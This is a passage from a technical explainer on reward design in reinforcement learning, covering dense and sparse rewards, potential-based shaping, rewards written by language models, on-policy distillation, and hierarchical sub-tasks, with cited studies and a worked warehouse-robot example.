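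For comparison, Oppliger and colleagues gave other agents a reward of −1 for every step and the same 100 at the end. These agents learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end of training. By then, the agents with the dense reward succeeded in every simulated alignment for all three types of crystal. On real crystals, they needed only one or two more steps on average than in simulation.

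The dense reward saved time here and did no visible harm. It was exact, because the simulator provides the crystal's true orientation, and it didn't specify how to read the pattern. The agents learned to follow lines of high symmetry towards the target, much as human experts do. The designers knew this strategy but hadn't taught it to the agents or built it into the reward.

*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn to predict the results of their actions and use the predictions to plan a few steps ahead. With a sparse reward, every plan that falls short of the goal has a predicted reward of zero, so the agent has little basis for choosing between plans. SLOPE uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential for reward shaping. It also biases the estimates slightly upwards so that rare successes count for more. Nobody has to design this potential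 by hand, and it improves as the agent learns.

The SLOPE paper compares its method with earlier ones on ManiSkill3, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. One of these, DEMO3, normally uses hand-designed stages and gives a higher reward for each later stage the agent reaches.

| Method | Help beyond the sparse reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | None | 0% |
| MoDem | Demonstrations | 55.0% |
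| DEMO3 without stages | Demonstrations | 54.8% |
| DEMO3 with stages | Demonstrations and hand-made stage rewards | 74.0% |
| SLOPE | Demonstrations and its own value estimates | 92.0% |

Stage rewards improved DEMO3's performance by 19 percentage points, but SLOPE did even better without them. This supports the critics' view that a better learning method can replace hand-made guidance. But when Li and colleagues added stage rewards to SLOPE in further tests, its performance improved significantly, so the stages still provided information that SLOPE hadn't learned without them.

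The 92% result also depended partly on dense rewards, because SLOPE began with between 5 and 100 demonstrations of each ManiSkill3 task from an agent trained with dense rewards and full access to the simulator's state. Li and colleagues also ran SLOPE with no demonstrations and a fully sparse reward. It still learned to succeed, while TD-MPC2 received almost no reward.

In an experiment with real robots, SLOPE pushed a cube to its goal in 65% of trials after about an hour of training, compared with 15% for DEMO3. Each method had only 20 trials, so luck may have affected the results. During training, a person watched both robots and took over when they went wrong.

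A plain sparse reward can do much worse than a plain dense one. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026) trained agents on 12 ManiSkill tasks using SAC, the algorithm from the Reacher experiment. Agents rewarded only for success completed 17% of attempts, compared with 74% for agents trained with the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards. The tasks include inserting a peg and plugging in a charger, which random movement is very unlikely to achieve.

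### How people choose rewards

The dense reward in an experiment is one of many that the designers could have written. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, adjusting it after seeing how the agent did.

Booth and colleagues suspected that this process produces rewards that work with only one algorithm or one set of settings. They tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for every step on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A designer writes a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

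They tried 5,196 such rewards with a simple learner and ranked them by how well the agent did at the real task. Then they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11.

Across 107 rewards written by people, correlations between the results of four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of these rewards led to a total score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to about 139,000 versus 15,000. For A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse one that matched the real score.

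The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, each had an hour to train the best agent they could. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of the participants added to it. In 53% of cases, the final reward made the wrong policy best in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm but didn't submit it.

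Most participants chose rewards by ranking how good each situation was. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because each step there earns 0.3, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way.

This was a single artificial task, and an hour is much less than a designer would normally spend. The results still make comparisons of dense and sparse rewards harder to interpret. A dense reward may lose because its designer wrote it badly, or win because they tuned it to the algorithm in the test. The participants knew what a good strategy looked like but misjudged how their rewards would add up over time, which is not the mistake critics emphasise.

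### Rewards written by language models

A language model might write better rewards than people do. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which a language model writes several candidate rewards as code. Eureka trains an agent on each one, keeps the best reward, and gives the model statistics from training so that it can write improved versions.

Lee and colleagues argue that these statistics don't show how the agent does the task. Their Reward Design Agent uses a model that can interpret both text and video. The model divides a written instruction into sub-tasks and writes a reward with a part for each. After training, it uses recordings of the agent to score each sub-task, explains what went wrong, and revises the sub-tasks and the reward code.

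On the 12 tabletop tasks, agents succeeded in 90% of attempts with the Reward Design Agent and 87% with Eureka, compared with 74% with the hand-written dense rewards. On four harder tasks with a simulated humanoid, agents succeeded in 8% of attempts with the hand-written rewards, 42% with the Reward Design Agent, and slightly more with Eureka.

Part of this advantage comes from trying many rewards. In the humanoid tasks, both systems generated eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds, while the benchmark had one hand-written reward per task. When Lee and colleagues cut the candidates from eight to one in tests on two tasks, the Reward Design Agent's success rate fell from 100% to 20%.

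Rewards written by models clearly let agents learn tasks that they couldn't learn from the hand-written ones. It is less clear whether they also lead to a wider range of strategies, and results on one humanoid task suggest they can narrow the range instead. The instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. In an early round with the Reward Design Agent, it leaned its torso against the package and pushed it all the way to the target.

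The video model marked the torso push down because the humanoid wasn't using both hands properly. It then changed the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands were touching it. Later agents pushed with their hands, and their average rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. (Another language model gave these ratings after watching videos.)

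Throwing the package broke the instruction to maintain contact, and a designer with fragile goods would want to prevent it. But the instruction didn't mention hands. The model added that requirement when it divided the task into sub-tasks, and training then eliminated the torso push even though it worked. Automating reward design can therefore replace the designer's assumptions with the model's, and the designer may not notice what the new assumptions rule out.

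Sub-tasks caused another problem in a basketball task, where the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. The rewards for catching discouraged it from trying to throw. Lee and colleagues list such conflicts between earlier and later sub-tasks as an unsolved weakness of their method.

### Withdrawing or reweighting the extra reward

Designers can also use a dense reward early, when the agent most needs guidance, and then remove it. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called Dense2Sparse, which trains the agent on a dense reward for a fixed number of episodes and on a sparse reward after that.

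The Dense2Sparse experiments used a simulated arm that had to reach for a block or lift it. A neural network estimated the block's position from a camera image, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres. The dense reward was often slightly wrong because it relied on this estimate, while the sparse reward was accurate. In the lifting task, agents succeeded in 99% of attempts with Dense2Sparse, 65% with the dense reward alone and 60% with the sparse reward alone.

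In the reaching task, the sparse reward alone led to 95% success and the other methods to 100%. When the researchers shifted the camera by 10 degrees, which made the position estimates much worse, success fell to 33% with the sparse reward but stayed at almost 100% with Dense2Sparse.

These large gains come from removing errors in the reward rather than from removing the designer's ideas about the task. Luo and colleagues also trained agents on a dense reward that used the block's true position, and those agents lifted the block just as reliably without any switch. The sparse reward for lifting wasn't very sparse, since it gave 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it.

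Removing a reward also doesn't undo everything the agent has learned from it. Suppose the warehouse designer later removes the door bonus of 0.3. The hatch route then scores best again, and a robot that still explores from the loading bay will eventually switch to it, but the simple learner that repeats its first success will keep using the door.

The designer must also decide when to withdraw the reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), let the learning algorithm decide how much the extra reward should count. Their agent trains on

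r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the task's own reward, f is the designer's shaping reward, and z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy using the combined reward. The second adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more of r alone. A weight can fall to zero, which removes the shaping reward, or become negative, which reverses it.

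The second step is difficult because z affects r only through the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. One makes the weights an input to the policy, so the algorithm can calculate directly how the policy responds to them. Another traces how the weights affected the latest policy update, and the third extends this to earlier updates.

The first test of these methods was balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, with a reward of −1 if the pole fell. In the version with a fixed set of moves, an agent without shaping learned to balance the pole for about 170 steps. With a helpful shaping reward, all the shaping methods tested came close to 200. When the shaping reward was reversed to penalise moves that straightened the pole, agents that followed it did badly throughout training. Agents using either of the update-tracing methods learned negative weights for the shaping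 reward and did better than the agent without shaping.

The method also handled shaping rewards that were helpful when the pole leaned one way and harmful when it leaned the other, and it did better than using a single weight for all states. Random shaping rewards were harder to overcome. With the fixed set of moves, the agents reached about 150 steps, fewer than with no shaping.

In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the shaping reward favoured using little force, which conflicted with moving well. Agents using the update-tracing methods first reduced their force, then increased it again, and finished with far more of the task's own reward than agents that fully followed the shaping reward.

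The method learns the weights from the agent's experience of the task's own reward. In the pole-balancing task, the agent gets this experience almost at once, because a badly balanced pole soon falls. The warehouse robot gets none until it finds a way out. If it leaves by the door, the method can learn that the door bonus leads to more exits. But the method has no evidence that the bonus is steering the robot away from the hatch until the robot has also used the hatch.

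## How expert advice turns a long-term problem into supervised learning

An adviser who knew V*, the value of every state under the best policy, could warn the warehouse robot on its first move that it was taking the slower route. Learning the route would then be close to supervised learning. Real advisers know V* only roughly, and their estimates are likely to be worst for routes they have never tried. How much these errors harm learning depends on how many steps the learner looks ahead before it relies on the adviser's estimates.

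### When every reward is a label

Suppose the designer uses V* as the potential in potential-based shaping. The shaped reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ is

r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

By definition, V*(s) is the highest expected value of r(s, a) + γV*(s′) over all actions a in state s. The best action therefore has an expected shaped reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one.

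In the warehouse, the loading bay is worth 0.656 and the first square towards the hatch is worth 0.729, so a step towards the hatch earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0. A step towards the door commits the robot to a route worth 0.478, so it earns 0.478 − 0.656 = −0.178. The robot receives the full penalty for the slower route as soon as it chooses that route, instead of finding out seven moves later. Its planning horizon, the number of steps it must look ahead to choose well, is one.

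Barto and Dietterich argued that a learner can't recognise the better of two options without examining both. Shaping with V* removes this difficulty because a reward of 0 marks the right move, as a label would. The robot still has to try moves until one earns 0, whereas a painted arrow would show it the right move in advance. But the robot can make at most three mistakes on each of the five squares it leaves on the hatch route, or 15 in all. If it moved at random, it would need about 1,024 episodes to get out that way once.

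The learner also has to be set up to consider only immediate rewards. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) points out that an ordinary algorithm given these rewards still estimates long-term consequences, so it doesn't take advantage of the shortcut.

Anyone who can supply V* has already solved the task. V* accounts for the hatch, so the robot loses nothing by following their advice, but it doesn't discover anything itself.

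### Looking a few steps beyond the adviser

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied advisers whose values are wrong. Their learner receives an estimate V̂(s) of the value of each state, uses it as a potential, and looks for the policy with the highest shaped return over the next k steps. The shaping terms cancel along the way, so the learner maximises the expected value of

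r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV̂(sₖ₊₁) − V̂(s₁)

It counts k real rewards and takes the adviser's word for everything after that.

With k = 1, this becomes AggreVaTe, an imitation method that Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell introduced in 2014. AggreVaTe picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted next-state value, as estimated by the adviser. If the adviser's values correctly describe how well some expert does, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. As k grows, the adviser's estimate counts for less, and with no limit on k, the learner does ordinary reinforcement learning on the original task.

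Suppose the warehouse adviser knows only the door route. It gives correct values along that route and 0 to every square on the way to the hatch. With k = 4 or less, the hatch route appears to be worth 0, because the robot consults the adviser before it reaches the exit. With k = 5, the robot counts the reward at the exit itself, and the hatch route is worth 0.656 against 0.478 for the door. The robot still has to find those five moves, and the advice makes this harder because the first step towards the hatch has a shaped reward of −0.478, which the robot recovers only on the fifth move.

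Sun and colleagues calculated how much bad advice can reduce the learner's return, assuming that V̂ differs from V* by ε in every state. For k = 1, they constructed a task in which the learner falls short of the optimal return by at least an amount proportional to γε/(1 − γ). For larger k, they proved that the shortfall in any task is at most proportional to γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

| Steps the learner looks ahead (k) | Shortfall when γ = 0.9 | Kind of result |
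|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9ε | At least this much in the worst case |
| 5 | 1.44ε | At most this much in any task |
| 10 | 0.54ε | At most this much in any task |

These figures leave out a constant factor, which is 2 in both proofs.

In the worst-case task, the learner can move at each step to a state with a cost of 0 or one with a cost of 1. The adviser estimates the future cost at just over 0.5 for the first state and just under 0.5 for the second. Each estimate is off by only about 0.5, but together they rank the worse state as better. A learner with k = 1 therefore moves to a state with a cost of 1 every time, for a total cost of 9.

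Sun and colleagues conclude that looking further ahead beats one-step imitation by at least the gap between the two bounds. This holds for tasks like the one they constructed, but not when a poor adviser still ranks the actions correctly, because one-step imitation then already finds the best policy.

ε measures what the adviser doesn't know. An expert who always uses the door can be exactly right about every square on that route and completely wrong about the hatch. Undiscovered strategies are therefore likely to lie where the adviser's errors are largest. The bounds say little about such a case, because they depend on the single worst error. The door-only adviser is wrong by 1 about the last square before the exit on the hatch route, so even the bound for k = 10 allows the robot to lose more than the whole reward, although looking five steps ahead is enough to prefer the hatch.

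Sun and colleagues trained an expert with ordinary reinforcement learning and estimated its value function from recordings. They gave the learner these estimates but no access to the expert. In one task, the learner had to swing up a two-jointed pendulum and got no reward until it succeeded. Learners with k above 1 did much better than one-step imitation. When episodes lasted only 200 steps, learners with k = 50 and k = 100 also clearly outperformed reinforcement learning without advice. In four tasks with continuous movement, one-step imitation learned very little. The recordings covered only a small part of the situations a learner could encounter, so the estimates were poor elsewhere, and k had to be about 20–30% of the episode length.

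### Relying on the adviser less during training

Cheng and colleagues replace the cut-off after k steps with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The adviser supplies h(s), a guess at V*(s), and the learner trains with

reward r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

At each step, a share 1 − λ of the estimated future reward comes from the adviser and the rest from the learner's own experience. With λ = 1 the learner faces the original task, and with λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − discount factor), by a common rule of thumb, and the effective discount factor here is λγ. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps at λ = 1, about 1.8 at λ = 0.5, and 1 at λ = 0.

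Cheng and colleagues proved that the shortfall of any policy π in the original task is the sum of two terms:

Regret = λ[Ṽ*(d₀) − Ṽ^π(d₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × [Ṽ*(d^π) − Ṽ^π(d^π)]

Bias = [V*(d₀) − Ṽ*(d₀)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × E[h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′)]

Here Ṽ is a value in the altered task, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and d^π is the distribution of states that π visits. E is an average over the states that π moves to.

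Regret measures how far π falls short of the best policy for the altered task. More training can reduce it, and a shorter horizon makes this easier. Bias is the loss that remains even if the learner solves the altered task perfectly, because the advice has changed which policy scores best. It disappears if λ = 1 or if h = V*.

If h is within ε of V* everywhere, a line in the proof simplifies to a bias of at most 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ), or 18(1 − λ)ε when γ = 0.9. This bound falls linearly from 18ε at λ = 0 to 0 at λ = 1. The value at λ = 0 matches the loss in Sun and colleagues' worst case once the factor of 2 is included.

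The bias is easier to interpret when h is "improvable", meaning that in every state some action makes r + γh(s′) at least as large as h(s). Any policy's value function has this property. When h is improvable, the limit on the bias depends only on how much the adviser undervalues the states that the best policy visits, so undervaluing other states does no harm. The door-only adviser undervalues every square on the way to the hatch. In the altered task, the hatch route is worth (0.9λ)⁴ and the door route is still worth 0.478, so the robot chooses the hatch only if λ is above about 0.92.

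A policy that earns more reward can be a worse adviser than one that earns less. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten squares, where the best policy always walks right, through a penalty, to reach later rewards. They compared two advisers: a policy that moved at random and a short-sighted policy that scored higher from the starting square. The random policy gave better guidance because its values rose and fell along the row in the same way as V*. At λ = 0.5, the learner found the best policy when it used the random policy's values as h, but not when it used the short-sighted policy's values.

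In practice, their method raises λ towards 1 during training, so the learner ends up optimising the original task. In simulated tests it learned faster than the same algorithm without advice, especially when an arm had to reach a target with a sparse reward, but it may have settled on a worse policy in a swimming task. For a hopping robot, the best setting kept λ near 0.95 throughout, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98. With that amount of training, the benefit of a shorter horizon outweighed the bias it introduced.

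The learner did worse with ordinary potential-based shaping, which used the same values but left the horizon unchanged, than with no shaping. Sun and colleagues had found that such shaping helped, but they used a different algorithm. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference between shaping and their own method to the scale of the shaped rewards, because their algorithm is very sensitive to it.

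### A teacher that scores every token

Many developers of language models now use a form of expert advice called on-policy distillation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The model in training, called the student, writes a response. A second model, the teacher, then scores every token of it. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, write the score of token yᵢ after the text sᵢ as

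Aᵢ = log π_T(yᵢ | sᵢ) − log π_S(yᵢ | sᵢ)

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the token. If the teacher gives it 60% and the student 20%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student 50%, the score is about −3.9.

The score's average over the student's own choices is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The negative of this average is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. As with V* shaping, the learner needs to look only one step ahead, because each token is credited only with its own score. Unlike V* shaping, which rewards the action that leads to the highest return, distillation rewards agreement with the teacher.

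The distillation objective can also be written in terms of a reward. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats a token's reward as positive if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than a fixed reference model does. Distillation then maximises this implied reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains why training on a teacher's token-by-token scores is fast. When a student gets an arithmetic problem wrong and receives only an outcome reward, the student learns only that its answer was wrong, not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a slip in the arithmetic. A teacher gives a 1,000-token response 1,000 scores instead of one. Process rewards, which grade the steps of a solution, are less detailed than scores for every token.

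However, those scores overlap a great deal. Yao and colleagues trained a small student on a fixed set of its own responses to one mathematics problem, using only the first part of each response. Scoring more than about 1,024 tokens barely improved the student's results on other problems. When they trained on a single block of 1,024 tokens, the student's disagreement with the teacher also fell by 46–70% in the blocks they left out.

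In *VLA-OPD*, Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the gain in speed with simulated robots. Their student models started with one demonstration per task. On tasks with many stages, distillation raised the success rate to almost 80% in 50 training steps, while reinforcement learning with a sparse reward took about 150 steps to reach the same rate. But the teacher had already done the exploration during its own reinforcement learning, and distillation passed on what it had found.

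### What still differs from supervised learning

In on-policy distillation, the teacher labels the states that the student's own behaviour leads to, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the designers choose the examples. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares on-policy distillation to interactive imitation learning. When the student makes a mistake, it gets advice on how to recover, unlike the imitation-trained car when it drifts off the road. The second part of Cheng and colleagues' regret also depends on how well the learner acts in the states it gets itself into, even if it looks one step ahead.

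The source of the training states affects how well a robot handles new tasks. When Zhong and colleagues trained robots on fixed demonstrations, success on some tasks outside the training set fell almost to zero. Distillation and reinforcement learning, which both use the robot's own attempts, largely avoided this drop.

Yu and colleagues compared how much different kinds of training changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In one set of matched models, supervised learning changed the weights by 0.83% and left 27% of them visibly unchanged. The figures were 0.05% and 83% for on-policy distillation, and 0.07% and 78% for reinforcement learning. Another model trained by reinforcement learning changed much more, so the pattern isn't universal. Still, the distillation result suggests that changes this small don't require a sparse reward.

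The student learns more than correct answers from its teacher. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), distillation still worked when the teacher couldn't solve any of the training problems. Another teacher, trained by the same recipe as the student, didn't help even when it could solve all of them.

Because the student chooses the states, it can also reach states where the teacher's advice is poor. *Residual Advantage* (2026) warns that a strong problem-solver isn't necessarily a good teacher, especially once the student has left the paths the teacher would take. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher was the least effective for a small student. Weaker teachers were easier to learn from, but their students soon stopped improving.

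### When the teacher and the reward disagree

If a student finds the hatch when its teacher knows only the door, it succeeds at the task but gets low scores for its moves. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where pulling the student towards the teacher makes it unlearn a correct answer. Conversely, when the teacher also assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the student gets almost no correction. The paper's proposed solution is to use the teacher's scores only on responses where they push the student in the same direction as the outcome reward.

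*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works out when following the teacher at a single token lowers the student's expected reward. The student has to finish the response itself, so the value of each possible token depends on how well the student does after it. If the student tends to do worse after the tokens that the teacher prefers, a small move towards the teacher makes success less likely. For example, a strong teacher might start a proof with a method that the student can't carry out.

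According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), one training step can both increase the student's success rate and bring it closer to the teacher if the teacher's preferences amount to a reward-based improvement on the student's current policy. A teacher can be more accurate than the student without meeting this condition.

Large disagreements with the teacher are also a poor guide to what the student most needs to learn. In *Dense Is Not Enough*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had students continue from 286 points in their own attempts at long tasks, both with and without a one-sentence hint. The hint brought no benefit in 37% of cases, and the size of the disagreement only weakly predicted whether the hint would help. They measured benefit by the probability the teacher assigned to the student's next moves, so the test may have missed hints that led the student to succeed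 in ways the teacher rated unlikely.

The obvious way to combine the two signals is to add them. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a frozen copy of the student, given the correct answer, as the teacher. An outcome reward gives every token in a response the same credit, while the teacher scores each token separately. The two signals had opposite directions at about 40% of tokens. The outcome reward's signal was also between about 1,400 and 13,000 times stronger, so it could easily overwhelm the teacher's.

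In a run of 500 training steps on school mathematics problems, a small model trained on the simple sum of the teacher's signal and the outcome reward ended with an average reward of 0. Jiang and colleagues prevented this collapse by rescaling the two signals and giving the teacher less weight at tokens where it opposed the outcome reward, which raised the final average to 0.87. But training on the outcome reward alone also collapsed, so conflict with the teacher can't be the only cause.

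### Students that outperform their teachers

If distillation only copied the teacher, the student could at best equal it. Several studies report both scores.

| Task and student | Teacher | Plain distillation | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | 93.9% | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Household tasks in a text world, 4-billion-parameter student (Sun, Wu and colleagues) | 49.3% | 42.8% | 52.4% |
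| Online shopping, same student | 19.0% | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| Science tasks, same student | 28.7% | 20.5% | 23.4% |
| Household tasks, smaller student with a teacher trained on them | 71.4% | 40.4% | 46.3% |

The modified method for the robots used distillation first, then reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. Sun, Wu and colleagues' method concentrates on the points where a hint improves the student's next moves. When the teacher was a large general model with no special training for the tasks, their students outperformed it on two of the three kinds of task. But the student remained far behind the teacher that had learned the household tasks by reinforcement learning.

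*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports a similar result on six sets of problems. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% with a modified method, compared with 73.8% for its teacher and about 65.7% for plain distillation.

A student's score can rise without the student finding a new strategy. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation mostly made students more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. Their single-attempt success rate after distillation never reached the share of problems they could previously solve in at least one of many attempts. That share changed by about 0.1 or less in most experiments.

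Students can still learn procedures that they could rarely carry out before. In the artificial tasks of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four student models went from almost no correct answers to more than 95% when the teacher had a skill they lacked, but reached no more than about 30% when the teacher knew facts they lacked. Because the teacher already had the skill, this result shows transfer rather than discovery.

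Distillation can also make a student try a narrower range of things. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues found that the usual objective makes responses less diverse because it pushes the student toward the teacher's most confident choices. Zhong and colleagues found that distillation preserved more variety than training only on the teacher's top choice, and that this narrower training left their robots with too little variation to explore well.

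*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of a teacher holding back a better student. Small models learning tasks with many turns overtook their teachers partway through training, then got worse as distillation continued. The teacher mostly corrected mistakes early on, but it increasingly trained the students out of successful choices that it would not have made itself. When the researchers stopped the teacher from overriding those choices, the students finished up to 20 percentage points above it. This required knowing which attempts had succeeded, which the teacher's scores alone do not show.

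## Hand-made sub-tasks and the policies they rule out

A designer who can't score every move may still know the stages of a task. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the designer divides the task into sub-tasks, and the agent learns how to do each one, how to combine them, or both. This can make learning much faster, but it can also rule out good policies, as the two fixed sub-tasks in the warehouse ruled out every policy that uses the hatch. How much the agent loses depends on what the designer fixes and on what earns the agent reward within each sub-task.

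### What the designer writes and what the agent learns

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, let an agent choose options as well as single actions. An option is a reusable sub-policy, also called a skill. It specifies the states in which the agent may start it, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each state. "Go to the door" could be an option for the warehouse robot. In the simplest version, the designer writes every option in full and the agent learns only which one to start next. An earlier report, also called *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, allows for options that the agent learns itself. Its examples range from a muscle twitch to travelling to a distant city.

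In a hierarchy of abstract machines, the designer writes a program that leaves some decisions to the agent. Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, built these programs from simple machines that can take an action, call another machine or stop. The agent learns what to do at the points left open, called choice states. For example, the designer of a warehouse robot might write "follow the aisle to the next junction, then choose a direction", and the robot would learn only which way to turn. Parr and Russell point out that such a program can range from imposing no constraints to specifying a complete solution.

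*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes MAXQ, a method in which the designer sets a goal for each sub-task and the agent learns a policy for it. The designer specifies when each sub-task ends, which actions or smaller sub-tasks the agent may use in it, and a pseudo-reward for each way it can end. The agent receives these pseudo-rewards only during training.

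Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked locations and drop them off at one of the four, possibly the same one. The reward is -1 for each action and 20 for a successful delivery. The designer divides the task into getting the passenger and delivering them, and both use a sub-task for driving to a given location.

MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two parts:

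Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here V(a, s) is the expected reward while the agent carries out a, which may be a single action or a whole sub-task, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from then until sub-task i ends. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, whose destination is seven moves further on. Getting the passenger takes two actions, so V is −2. Delivering them takes eight more and earns 20, so C is 12. Choosing to get the passenger is then worth 10 at the top level.

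### Three standards for the best policy

The best policy overall is the one with the highest return among all possible policies. For the warehouse robot, that is the hatch route.

A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest return among policies consistent with the designer's hierarchy. If the fixed sub-tasks are "reach the door" and "reach the exit", the hierarchically optimal policy is the door route. Dietterich cites proofs that the standard algorithms for fixed options and for abstract machines converge to this kind of policy.

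A recursively optimal policy meets a weaker standard. The policy for each sub-task is the best one for that sub-task alone, given the policies of any smaller sub-tasks it uses. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a policy of this kind. Such a policy can earn a lower return than the best policy the hierarchy allows, because the quickest way to finish one sub-task may leave the agent badly placed for the next.

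### Leaving a room by the wrong exit

Dietterich uses a two-room maze to show how hand-made sub-tasks can rule out policies. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room. It can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Two exits connect the left room to the right room. The best route to the goal earns a total reward of −2 from the upper exit and −6 from the lower exit. The designer defines one sub-task for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal, and gives both exits a pseudo-reward of 0.

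Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one. Within the sub-task of leaving the room, the lower exit scores −2 and the upper one −4, so the robot learns to use the lower exit. But the whole route scores −2 − 6 = −8 through the lower exit and −4 − 2 = −6 through the upper one. The robot makes the same mistake from any square where the lower exit is nearer by fewer than four moves.

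The hierarchy allows the better route, because a robot that leaves by the upper exit has still left the room. The loss comes from training the robot to leave as quickly as possible. In the warehouse, by contrast, "reach the door" can end in only one place, so the loss comes entirely from the designer's choice of sub-tasks.

| Standard | Warehouse with two fixed sub-tasks | Maze, from the example square |
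|---|---|---|
| Best policy overall | Hatch, 0.656 | Upper exit, −6 |
| Best policy consistent with the hierarchy | Door, 0.478 | Upper exit, −6 |
| Best policy for each sub-task taken alone | Door, 0.478 | Lower exit, −8 |

The designer can fix the maze by giving the upper exit a pseudo-reward of −2 and the lower one −6. Within the sub-task, the upper exit then scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower one −2 − 6 = −8, so the robot correctly chooses the upper exit. But these pseudo-rewards are the values of the two exits under the best policy. To set them, the designer must know the length of the best route from each exit to the goal, and so must already have solved the second room.

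A rough guess at the pseudo-rewards can be good enough for some squares. From the example square, the robot picks the upper exit as long as that exit's pseudo-reward is more than 2 higher than the lower exit's. A designer who guessed a difference of 3 would get this square right, but the robot might still choose badly from a square slightly closer to the lower exit.

The agent can also learn the exit values. Dietterich describes a method by Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin that guesses these values, solves the sub-tasks, and uses the results to update the guesses. It converges to the best policy the hierarchy allows, but it has to solve the sub-tasks repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning the whole task without a hierarchy.

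In practice, Dietterich gave every desirable ending a pseudo-reward of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. This worked well on the problems he tested, but he warns that it is easy to define the endings badly. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer ends the sub-task for the right room when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. If both endings count as success, the robot will usually go to the nearer one. From most squares it will go back into the left room, where its sub-task is to leave again, so it will move between the rooms forever.

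### Two ways to use the same list of stages

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the designer can describe the stages of a task without making the agent optimise each one separately. A reward machine is a small diagram of the task's stages, with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards. In one example, an agent has to take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves from its first stage to its second when the agent picks up coffee, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

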